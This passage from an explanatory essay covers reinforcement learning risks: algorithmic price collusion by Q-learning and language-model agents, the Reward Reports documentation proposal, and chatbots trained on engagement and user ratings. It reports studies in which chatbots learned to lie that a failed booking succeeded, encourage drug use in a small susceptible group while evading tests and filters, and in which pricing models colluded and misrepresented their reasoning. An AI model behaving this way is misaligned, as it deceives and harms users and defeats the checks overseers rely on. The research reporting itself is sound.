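where $\pi$ is the average profit per firm at the end, $\pi_N$ the profit at competitive prices and $\pi_M$ the profit if the firms priced as a single monopolist. At 0 the market is competitive and at 1 the firms have the full monopoly profit. If the petrol stations earned 8 a day each, the index would be 0.5.

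The profit gain averaged 85 per cent over the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 70 and 80 per cent. A competitor that entered and left at random lowered it further, to below 60 per cent.

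To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other agent, still following its learned policy, lowered its own price in the next period. The first agent, once free to set its own price again, usually kept it low as well. Both prices then rose back to their earlier level, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost the first agent money overall. When the forced cut was small, both agents went on to price below it, which makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as a gradual return to the earlier prices.

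When the researchers made punishment impossible or worthless, most of the effect disappeared. Agents without memory, which could not punish, made only modest extra profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, which made punishment worth little, the profit gain was 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed one. The discount factor therefore affects whether two sellers compete, just as it affects whether changing the user is worthwhile for a feed.

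### Learning about prices the agent did not charge

A different choice in the learning rule can also produce high prices or remove them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 2 to make. Buyers choose the cheaper offer, paying up to 10, and the sellers split the market if their prices are equal. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, depending on the set of allowed prices. The agents place no value on future profit and remember no past prices, so they cannot collude as economists define the term.

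Asker and colleagues ran each of three learning rules 100 times. Under the first, which they call asynchronous updating, an agent learns only about the price it charged. The median final price under this rule was 8.34, and the lowest in any of its runs was 5.06.

In one run, the sellers settled on a price of 8.89. Each seller earns about 3.4 at that price, half of the 6.9 margin. A seller that charged one step less would take the whole market and earn about 6.8. But the agent's estimate of what that lower price would earn is out of date, because it comes from earlier attempts, some of which failed because the rival was charging less at the time. The agent never tries the lower price again because 8.89 looks better.

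Under the second rule, perfect synchronous updating, the agent also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, so it immediately learns when undercutting would have been profitable. All 100 runs ended at a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods.

This requires the seller to know its rival's price and how demand works, which it may not know. The third rule uses only the fact that demand falls as price rises. An agent that sold nothing at 5 can conclude that it would have sold nothing at 6 either, and lower its estimate for 6. With this rule, final prices ranged from 2.03 to 3.84, so a basic economic assumption removed most of the increase. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also reports a formal proof that updating all the estimates at once prevents collusion between learning agents of a similar type.

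In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that Asker's agents explored mechanically. The agents' starting estimates were all too high, so they tried one price after another until one earned no less than its estimate. The paper argues that agents that learn only from their own prices do find genuinely collusive strategies if they explore randomly. This seems right about the earlier experiment, where forcing a price cut produced good evidence of punishment. But shoppers are still overcharged if agents set high prices by mistake, and in Asker's market the high prices lasted.

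### Would it happen outside a simulation?

Critics have several reasons to doubt that pricing agents would collude in real markets. At a mid-range setting, Calvano's agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which Q-learning agents that keep exploring heavily do not collude, and other work in which collusion breaks down when agents move from the market they trained in to a new one. It also finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in commercial pricing.

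Calvano and colleagues had anticipated some of these criticisms. Their agents began to earn extra profit long before their behaviour settled, and a company could do much of the training offline. To test whether the learned behaviour would transfer, the researchers matched trained agents with new opponents and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, which supports the critics, but it recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers also conceded that their market was highly simplified, that competing firms may use different algorithms, and that the speed of learning remained an open problem.

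The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public and for which pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins when they adopted it. They could not see the algorithms or which stations used them, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations did, mostly in the summer of 2017.

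Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a particular station would. In Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), two of the researchers summarise the results. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, and the effect was much stronger where a station had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. If only some adopted, Assad and colleagues found no increase. (The figures of 9 and 28 per cent that people often quote come from an earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors.)

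Better forecasting of demand would probably have raised margins for stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but it doesn't establish that the stations' software learned to punish, because nobody outside the companies knows whether it used reinforcement learning or whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. Clark and Ershov wrote that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

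### Language models and trading agents

Language models avoid the problem of long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had general-purpose models, with no reinforcement learning on prices, set prices in a market like Calvano's. They instructed each model in ordinary language to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling it that its rival was a computer. After each period, the model saw everyone's prices and its own sales and profit.

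Each run lasted 300 periods, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The size of the increase depended on a few lines of the instructions. One version repeated that long-run profit mattered most, while another mentioned that a lower price sells more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. A seller could easily write either version without intending to fix prices.

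The models also wrote out reasons for their choices, and under the first version they mentioned avoiding price wars more often. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues stopped a run, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war from another run, and let the model continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the study found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and in markets where the firms used different kinds of agent.

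How far this extends to real businesses is still unclear. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real companies use different models, give them private instructions, and know different things about the market.

Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of trades can take place in days. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated Q-learning traders that each have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on that information, the price moves quickly towards the true value, leaving little profit. They earn more if they all hold back, but other investors do worse and the price reflects the asset's value less accurately.

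The traders could not see each other's orders, but they could compare the last price with what the asset turned out to be worth. When few random trades disturbed the price, they learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade heavily after a large one, which worked as a punishment. When the price was too noisy for that, they still earned more than they would have under competition, because of a bias in how they learned. A trader that had bad luck with heavy trading stopped doing it, so it rarely discovered that the poor results were due to chance. After good luck, it kept trading heavily, and further results corrected its overestimate. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second is similar to the mechanism that kept prices high in Asker's market.

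These results also come from simulations. But Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a type of stock order at Nasdaq that uses reinforcement learning.

### The law and the search for evidence

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that a violation of competition law generally requires an agreement, so firms whose agents reach high prices separately and without communicating usually break no law. The American cases on pricing software that the paper reviews all fit this requirement. The requirement is also why the lawsuits against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, allege that landlords used the software to coordinate.

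Investigators can rerun pricing software, which they cannot do with a human manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a copy of the firm's market. Clark and Ershov would flag an algorithm that retaliates against price cuts to keep prices high. A test for retaliation would have caught Calvano's agents but missed Asker's. *Learning to Charge More* also finds that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices permanently without any punishment. It would therefore be safer for an authority to examine the learning rule as well, and to check whether prices in the test market come down.

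An authority that relied on reading a language model's written reasoning would miss some overcharging. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets of two and three sellers. They measured separately whether a model's written reasoning matched what it was trying to do and whether it matched how it arrived at its prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misrepresented how it arrived at its prices. The model whose account of its pricing was most accurate still charged more than the competitive price. Written reasoning can still affect prices, as Fish and colleagues found when they replaced it.

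## The 2022 classification of design risks and the proposal for Reward Reports

Feeds and pricing agents harm people in different ways, but in both cases much depends on settings someone chose before release. Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert based a white paper on that observation. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in February 2022. The paper matches each of four design choices with a typical risk. It also proposes the Reward Report, a record of these choices that the developer would write and keep up to date.

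Their central claim is that the risk in reinforcement learning comes from the specification, meaning the actions, observations and rewards that the designer defined at the start. An agent that learns to drive well, for instance, depends on how somebody has defined good traffic flow. With an ordinary predictive model, by contrast, the main worry is the output, such as whether its decisions are fair, and an auditor can collect the outputs and test them. They conclude that somebody should examine a reinforcement learning system's specification before release, as well as its behaviour afterwards.

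### Three kinds of feedback

A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a rule that never changes. Gilbert and colleagues call this control feedback. The video app works the same way when a fixed policy responds to a user skipping a cookery clip by showing a chess clip.

Behavioural feedback changes the rule itself. A smart thermostat that keeps overshooting can learn to switch the furnace off sooner, and the video app can learn from thousands of skipped clips to show less cookery. In older control engineering, an engineer made these adjustments, and handing them to an algorithm makes responsibility harder to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible if someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to show that person nothing else.

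Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, occurs when a deployed system changes the wider world and that change alters what the system learns from. If a feed favours videos that hold attention, people who make videos for a living will make more of that sort, using outrage and conspiracy theories if those work. The agent then learns from a catalogue that it helped to create. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same four researchers and Snoswell, mentions a case in Los Gatos, California, where routing apps recommended a short cut through the suburbs and the drivers who took it congested the streets.

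Whether an effect counts as exo-feedback depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the environment. YouTube's 2018 agent added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it did not account for a video maker changing style over several months. An agent with a one-year horizon and data about video makers could plan for such changes. The follow-up expresses doubt that designers can include all such effects in the environment, because the agent would have to observe enough and look far enough ahead. I would add that including them might be worse than leaving them out, since an agent that predicts how video makers will respond can also steer them.

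### Four design choices and their risks

The white paper pairs the choices, risks and kinds of feedback as follows.

| Design choice | What the designer decides | Risk | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the agent plans, and over what | Inappropriate flow of information | All three |
| Defining rewards | What earns reward | Reward hacking | Behavioural |
| Pruning information | Which observations and actions to leave out | Regulatory capture | Control |
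| Training multiple agents | Which learning agents share an environment | Goodhart's law | Exogenous |

The phrase "inappropriate flow" draws on the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people gave the information. An agent needs information from parts of life that used to be separate in order to plan further ahead. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a recommender that measures how long users linger on each item, infers from this when they are about to leave, and shows them something to keep them there, although the users never meant to reveal anything by hesitating.

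This pairing holds only in part. A longer horizon makes such information more valuable, but the designer still has to collect it, and an agent that looks one minute ahead can also misuse private messages. The best evidence about horizons concerns overcharging, not privacy. Calvano's simulated sellers saw only each other's prices, yet they overcharged far more with a long horizon than with a short one. The white paper's own example of a car that brakes too late before a stop sign doesn't involve privacy either. The pairing fails partly because "horizon" covers both time and scope. In the follow-up's traffic example, it is a length of road.

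The link between rewards and reward hacking is more obvious. An agent rewarded for minutes watched might, for instance, learn to keep exhausted people watching. Engineers can look for this by removing one part of the reward at a time, retraining, and seeing how the behaviour changes. Gilbert and colleagues point out that several different rewards may pass such a test. They compare designing a dishwasher with teaching a child to wash dishes. Both can produce clean dishes, but the dishwasher also changes what the sink and towels are for, and engineers cannot tell from the test which of the two the designer intended. They therefore recommend measuring plenty of behaviour that earns no reward.

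The label also leaves out harms that involve no hacking. If a company wants people to keep watching past midnight and its agent gets them to, the agent has worked as intended.

Pruning, which means leaving out observations or actions so that the agent can learn more easily, can lead to regulatory capture, which usually means that a public regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose a company runs a fleet of self-driving cars that judge a four-way stop only by their distance from other vehicles, ignoring pedestrians' gaze and drivers' hand signals. If the fleet comes to dominate the city's traffic, its sensors become the main way anyone negotiates a junction. The city may then find it easier to change the junctions, or how pedestrians behave, than to change the cars. Gilbert and colleagues quote Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of a self-driving company, proposing to work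 with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate".

In a digital version, a dominant video platform might record complaints under only six headings. A regulator that relies on the platform's figures will tend to oversee those six problems, and harms that fit none of the headings will not appear in the statistics.

In both stories, the capture results mostly from the company's dominance. A small company can prune just as heavily and capture nobody, while a dominant company that recorded everything could still capture its regulator by being the only one with the data. Pruning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the risk that the white paper attaches to it. Lambert and colleagues, summarizing the same classification, say instead that pruning can change what the reward means for the agent and push risk onto external systems. That seems to me a better description of the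 danger. If a video app's agent cannot observe a user's age, it cannot learn that a twelve-year-old at two in the morning needs different treatment. Adding the user's age would send more personal information to the agent, which is the risk listed under horizon, so a designer cannot always reduce both risks.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. Gilbert and colleagues apply it to cases where somebody tries to control a metric and other agents learn to respond strategically. Training several agents together should reduce surprises after release, since each can learn to anticipate the others' reactions. But the agents may adjust to one another faster than a regulator can step in. Gilbert and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another briefly produced a trillion-dollar market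 loss. The crash is good evidence of how fast algorithms can react to one another, but it does not establish that any of those involved used reinforcement learning.

The link to Goodhart's law is the weakest of the four, because the law does not require several learning agents. It applied to a single boat in a racing game, and it applies to human video makers who pad their clips because a feed rewards watch time. Reward hacking is more or less Goodhart's law inside a single agent, so the same problem appears under two of the four headings. Several agents can also do harm when every metric measures what it should. Profit was a good measure of the goal set for Calvano's sellers, and it rose at shoppers' expense.

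For systems with several agents, Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show that the set-up works better than simpler methods, to limit how far losses can spread, and to specify the simulations in which regulators could check the learned behaviour. These requirements assume that somebody designed the whole system. If two petrol stations buy pricing software separately, nobody chose to train multiple agents, and neither owner could document in advance how the two policies will interact. Gilbert and colleagues concede that doing so is beyond current theory even for agents that one designer trains together.

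The classification has no separate row for exploration, which determines who receives the untested actions. Gilbert and colleagues also mostly treat pruning as something a designer may overdo. For an agent with a command line, the greater danger is often too little pruning, which leaves the agent able to reach computers it doesn't need.

### Is the specification really the cause?

The claim that risk lies in the specification is easiest to defend in pricing. An auditor could inspect each price Calvano's agents charged and find nothing wrong with it. Much of the difference in the agents' pricing came from the discount factor, which anybody could have read in the code before the first sale. The claim is harder to defend for feeds. Whether a long horizon will shift people's tastes depends on how they respond, and nobody can tell that from the reward function. Gilbert and colleagues accept this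 limit, which is why they want the documentation to continue after release. In the follow-up, they call it unrealistic to spell out every possible specification in advance.

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) focuses instead on what progress in the field would make possible: faster automation, new forms of online influence, and new safety risks in physical infrastructure. These concerns grow as the technology improves, regardless of who writes the specification.

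In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) start from the system's behaviour. They name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: its designers have not specified how it should reach its goal, it affects the world directly, it pursues a goal, and it plans over a long period. A language model with a web browser and a week-long task could have all four without learning anything from its users. Their account therefore fits much of today's software better than a classification that began with reinforcement learning, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know which setting to change. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people behind it.

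A blunter objection is that the company's aim causes the harm and the choice of algorithm matters little. A business that sells advertising will try to increase watch time with whatever method it has. YouTube gave watch time more weight in 2012, years before its REINFORCE agent, and Twitter's 2023 feed promoted hostile political posts using supervised predictions. Gilbert and colleagues raise a similar question when they ask whether political instability comes from the conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the company's decision to optimise a bad metric. In effect, they respond by widening the definition of RL to include engineers repeatedly testing new versions of a feed and keeping whichever earns the most engagement. They call this process "human-driven RL" and regard it as open to the same risks.

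I think the objection is largely right about feeds but largely wrong about prices. Asker's simulated sellers had the same profit goal under every learning rule, but only some of the rules led to high prices, so the difference did not come from a company's aim. Where the aim is the problem, documenting the reward will not fix it, because a company could honestly state that its agent maximises advertising revenue.

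### What goes into a Reward Report

A Reward Report has six parts. The follow-up defines each field and includes completed reports for several systems, including MovieLens, a film recommendation site that a research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed the MovieLens report from the site's published history, so it tests whether the form can record how a real system changes over time, but gives little evidence of whether a busy developer would keep the report up to date.

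The first part, system details, gives the owner, dates, a contact and further reading. In the next and central part, optimisation intent, the developer states the goal, the planning horizon and why a learned policy is better than a fixed one. MovieLens has a planning horizon of one step. It ranks films by the user's predicted rating and does not account for the effect of the current list on the user's later tastes. The developer then lists performance metrics, which are used in the reward or to tune the system, separately from oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of the reward. For MovieLens, the oversight metrics are the numbers of users, films, ratings and logins. These all measure activity, so they might not reflect a fall in users' enjoyment.

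This part also has a field for known failures. The MovieLens entry reports no reward hacking, but according to another field, the site's data are too coarse to detect whether its recommendations change users' preferences. The data include when a user rated a film but not when they watched it. The entry is therefore weak evidence that no reward hacking occurred, and readers have to compare two distant fields to see this.

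The institutional interface covers other organisations, affected people, explanations and ways to complain. MovieLens users can see their predicted ratings, choose between recommenders and post requests on a forum. Film producers are out of scope because the site is too small to affect them. That exclusion is reasonable for MovieLens, but a much larger site would have to revisit it.

Under implementation, the developer writes out the reward. For MovieLens it is

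$$\text{score} = 0.9\,P + 0.1\,Q$$

Here $P$ is the film's rank by the rating the model predicts this user will give it, and $Q$ is its rank by how many ratings all users gave it in the past ten days. Both ranks run from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. A film with the user's highest predicted rating but a popularity rank of 0.2 scores 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92. A film with a predicted rank of 0.95 that is the most popular on the site scores 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955 and appears above it. The small popularity term can thus reverse the order, and it may also make promoted films more popular, since films near the top of a list get more ratings.

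Implementation also covers data and practical tricks. MovieLens once made new users rate 15 films before it recommended anything. This took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6 per cent never finished, so the researchers replaced the requirement with a quick choice between groups of films. People who give up at this stage leave no ratings, so they are missing from the data of any model trained on ratings.

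The evaluation part lists the tests to run before and after release, and the standards the system must meet. The MovieLens report lists tests of accuracy, variety and popularity, and has "N/A" for standards. The last part, system maintenance, covers when the developer will revisit the report, which events would force an earlier review, and what has changed. Gilbert and colleagues consider this change log the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation.

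The MovieLens log omits the most relevant change, the addition of a popularity term to the reward. According to the section on metrics, the reward had no such term before version 4.0. The log entry for that version, dated November 2014, mentions the new interface, the choice of recommenders and the film artwork, but not the new term. If the people who invented the form can leave this out, a company's staff could too, without any bad intent.

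The most instructive log in the follow-up is a fictional one about an agent that advises self-driving cars near a motorway exit in California. After three months, officials notice that the agent is slowing diesel vehicles. They start monitoring diesel traffic but leave the agent alone, because accidents have not risen and drivers have not complained. Ten weeks later, residents of a nearby town complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles that now avoid the exit. The officials can find the cause by reading back through the log. They had noticed the behaviour early but missed the harm because they were looking for complaints from drivers, not from nearby residents.

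### An invented entry for the video app

A company that ran the video app might fill in the main fields like this. All of the details are invented.

| Field | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|
| Goal and horizon | Increase viewing over the coming weeks; discount factor 0.9 per day |
| Performance metric | Minutes watched before midnight |
| Oversight metrics | Minutes watched after midnight; share of surveyed users who are glad of the time they spent; complaints from people who appear in videos |
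| Known failure | Users who start a series late in the evening keep watching |
| Affected people | Viewers, video makers, and people in the videos, many of whom have no account |
| Recourse | Viewers can reset their history; people in videos can ask the company to stop recommending them |
| Exploration | One pick in twenty is random, from videos that staff have checked; none on children's accounts |
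| Rejected alternative | Survey answers as the reward, because too few users reply |
| Review triggers | Night viewing rises by 10 per cent, or the share of glad users falls by 5 points |

The change log would run as follows.

- **1.0, January.** The company releases the app. The discount factor is 0, so only the current day counts, and the reward is all minutes watched.
- **1.1, April.** Too many users leave within a month, so the team raises the discount factor to 0.9. It expects more return visits and no change in night viewing.
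- **1.2, June.** Return visits are up 6 per cent. Night viewing is up 14 per cent, which the team did not expect and which triggers a review. The team takes minutes after midnight out of the reward.
- **1.3, September.** Night viewing has lost only half of its rise. Video makers have begun to split one story into ten parts. The team leaves the reward alone and adds a survey question about unfinished stories.

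The follow-up recommends recording what the designers expect from each change, as in the April entry, so that they can later compare it with the result. An outside auditor who saw only the recommendations would have no reason to connect the June figures with a discount factor. An investigator could use the log to decide what to test, although it does not prove the connection, since people also stay up later in summer. The log helps here only if the company chose to measure night viewing. The published template has no separate field for exploration, so that row is an addition.

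### Adoption, and what companies publish instead

No company appears to have adopted Reward Reports as a regular practice. The closest example is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Gilbert and colleagues wrote it with help from Meta's team. While filling in the form, they found that, as of January 2023, Meta had not made public how often it would retrain the model, and the design team had not specified what sort of controversy would prompt a review.

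The lack of interest is probably partly due to legal risk. Gilbert and colleagues wanted the reports to work as "design receipts" for people suing a company. Somebody who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a report that lists a known failure and a safer alternative would be strong evidence of that. Its usefulness to plaintiffs is a good argument for making the reports compulsory, but it would also lead a company's lawyers to oppose writing one voluntarily. Trade secrets are another obstacle, and publishing a reward formula would help video makers to game it. A confidential report to a regulator would reduce both problems, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

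The white paper's legal scheme is also incomplete. It assigns regulatory capture to competition law, reward hacking to liability, and Goodhart's law to administrative law, which governs public agencies. It assigns no branch of law to inappropriate flow of information, although data protection seems the obvious choice. Coordinated prices are a matter for competition law, but the scheme would place them under Goodhart's law and therefore under administrative law.

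Gilbert and colleagues built Reward Reports on the model card, a document that companies publish to describe a finished model's recommended uses, test results and known ethical problems. The same model card applies when people put the model to new uses, whereas a Reward Report covers one deployment and begins before the model exists.

System cards, which AI developers publish with major releases, are much longer and concentrate on tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes the sources of training data and the training methods in general terms. Its chapter on reward hacking reports how often the models cheated in certain tests, but the card does not list the environments and rewards used to train them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is more specific about one reward. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly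 or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. A Reward Report would contain this kind of statement for every important part of the reward.

Developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution for Claude that Anthropic rewrote in January 2026. These describe aims more fully than any Reward Report would, and outsiders can judge a model against them. But they do not specify the rewards used in training. A company may want honest answers while its automatic grader checks only whether a program passes some tests. Reward hacking arises from this mismatch, which readers cannot see from the published aims alone.

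The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for recommenders. All but the smallest online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. At least once a year, and before releasing features likely to have a critical effect on the risks, they must assess how the design of their systems contributes to harms such as damage to minors or to public debate. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Regulators can also order them to explain a recommender's design, logic and testing.

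The assessment before release is close to what Gilbert and colleagues asked for and, unlike a Reward Report, it is compulsory. But the Act does not require a public record of the reward, the horizon or the rejected alternatives. A platform could tell its users that it considers "how long you watch similar videos" without telling them whether it is optimising for the next ten minutes or ten weeks.

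The EU's AI Act contains the closest legal equivalent to a Reward Report, although it covers general-purpose models and not feeds. Since August 2025, developers of new models, except some open ones, have had to keep technical documentation of their main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request but do not have to publish it.

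## Chatbots rewarded for approval, engagement or sales, since 2022

Nobody can write a formula that scores a chatbot's answer for usefulness the way a video app counts minutes watched. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of answers and train a second model to predict them. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. People approve of answers for many reasons besides usefulness.

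### How human comparisons become a reward

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a language model that already writes fluently, has it write several answers to the same prompt, and asks people which they prefer. Their choices train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose:

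$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. With a two-point lead the chance is 88 per cent.

The chatbot is now the agent, its action is an answer, and its reward is the reward model's score. Because the reward model can score answers without a person's help, the chatbot can train on millions of answers that no one reads. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, since the scores are only reliable for text similar to what people judged.

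Someone asks a chatbot whether their plan for a café is any good. One answer praises the idea warmly, and another points out that the rent would exceed the takings. A person comparing the two for half a minute may well prefer the praise. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why such ratings mislead: people like to have their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they often cannot see what the chatbot did. A reward model trained on the ratings learns these weaknesses along with people's good judgement. Flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of good advice is known as sycophancy.

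Some developers use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged. An answer that the chatbot would write once in a thousand attempts has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being among four candidates, but reinforcement learning could make it the usual answer. Experiments with best-of-four selection may therefore understate the effect of training a chatbot on the same reward.

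### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app with millions of daily users, who talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built a reward model to keep those users talking. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow, so the researchers labelled replies by what users did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. In another, it counted as satisfactory unless the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

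The chatbot wrote four replies to each message and the reward model picked one. Irvine and colleagues saw this method, called best-of-N selection, as a first step towards reinforcement learning. In live tests lasting about twelve hours, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether users kept talking lengthened conversations by 51 per cent compared with the same chatbot without it.

They also ran a thirty-day test on new users. All of these changes are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

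| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so conversation length was a poor proxy even for what the company wanted. In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues link conversations up to 70 per cent longer with a rise of over 30 per cent in retention. But the reward model that produced that rise lengthened conversations by only 17 per cent.

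The paper does not give the underlying retention rates, so a 30 per cent rise could mean that 13 users in a hundred came back instead of 10. It also reads like a draft, with the letter X in place of several numbers. More importantly, the researchers did not measure whether users were better off. An extra hour with a chatbot might comfort a lonely person, or it might replace a phone call to a friend, and the reward would be the same. The app asked users to rate some replies, but 84 per cent of those ratings were the maximum four stars, so little can be learned from them.

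Choosing among sixteen replies lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent, but Irvine and colleagues stayed with four because generating more replies would have cost more and made users wait longer.

### Rewarding thumbs-up from users who can be manipulated

Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when some users reward harmful behaviour. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings, because experiments on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They used the updated chatbot in the next round.

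Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which is simpler than most reinforcement learning algorithms and explores only through the randomness in the chatbot's replies. They call this reinforcement learning, which is fair because the chatbot learned from the results of its own actions and each round used fresh conversations. The horizon was one or two exchanges. They also tried horizons of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm.

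When simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the drug use. It also learned to tell users that their ticket was booked when the booking tool had failed, which they could not see. When users were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the risks, and when they asked political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views.

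It is unrealistic for every user in the therapy conversations to reward encouragement, so the researchers next made only a minority do so. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest were independent and gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated everyone else properly.

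A chatbot that treated all users the same way would earn more reward by giving sound advice, because encouragement would lose reward with 98 users and gain it with only two. But a policy can depend on what the agent observes, so the chatbot could use the background notes to earn high ratings from both groups. The researchers got the same result when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

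Targeting also makes the harm difficult to find. If 2 per cent of conversations were with susceptible users, and only those were harmful, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, their scores no longer differed.

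Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when it made up three quarters of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about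 the weather. The filter usually missed this, as a real customer might have.

The chatbot's written reasoning was not much help either, because when Williams and colleagues asked for it, the chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The training had not included written reasoning, but the chatbot still produced these justifications.

The study's weak point is that the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulation. They admit that their set-up for users considering a harmful action was unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the results and then rated the chatbot more highly. The study shows that training can find and exploit a small susceptible group, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the chatbot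 usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### Rewarding persuasion

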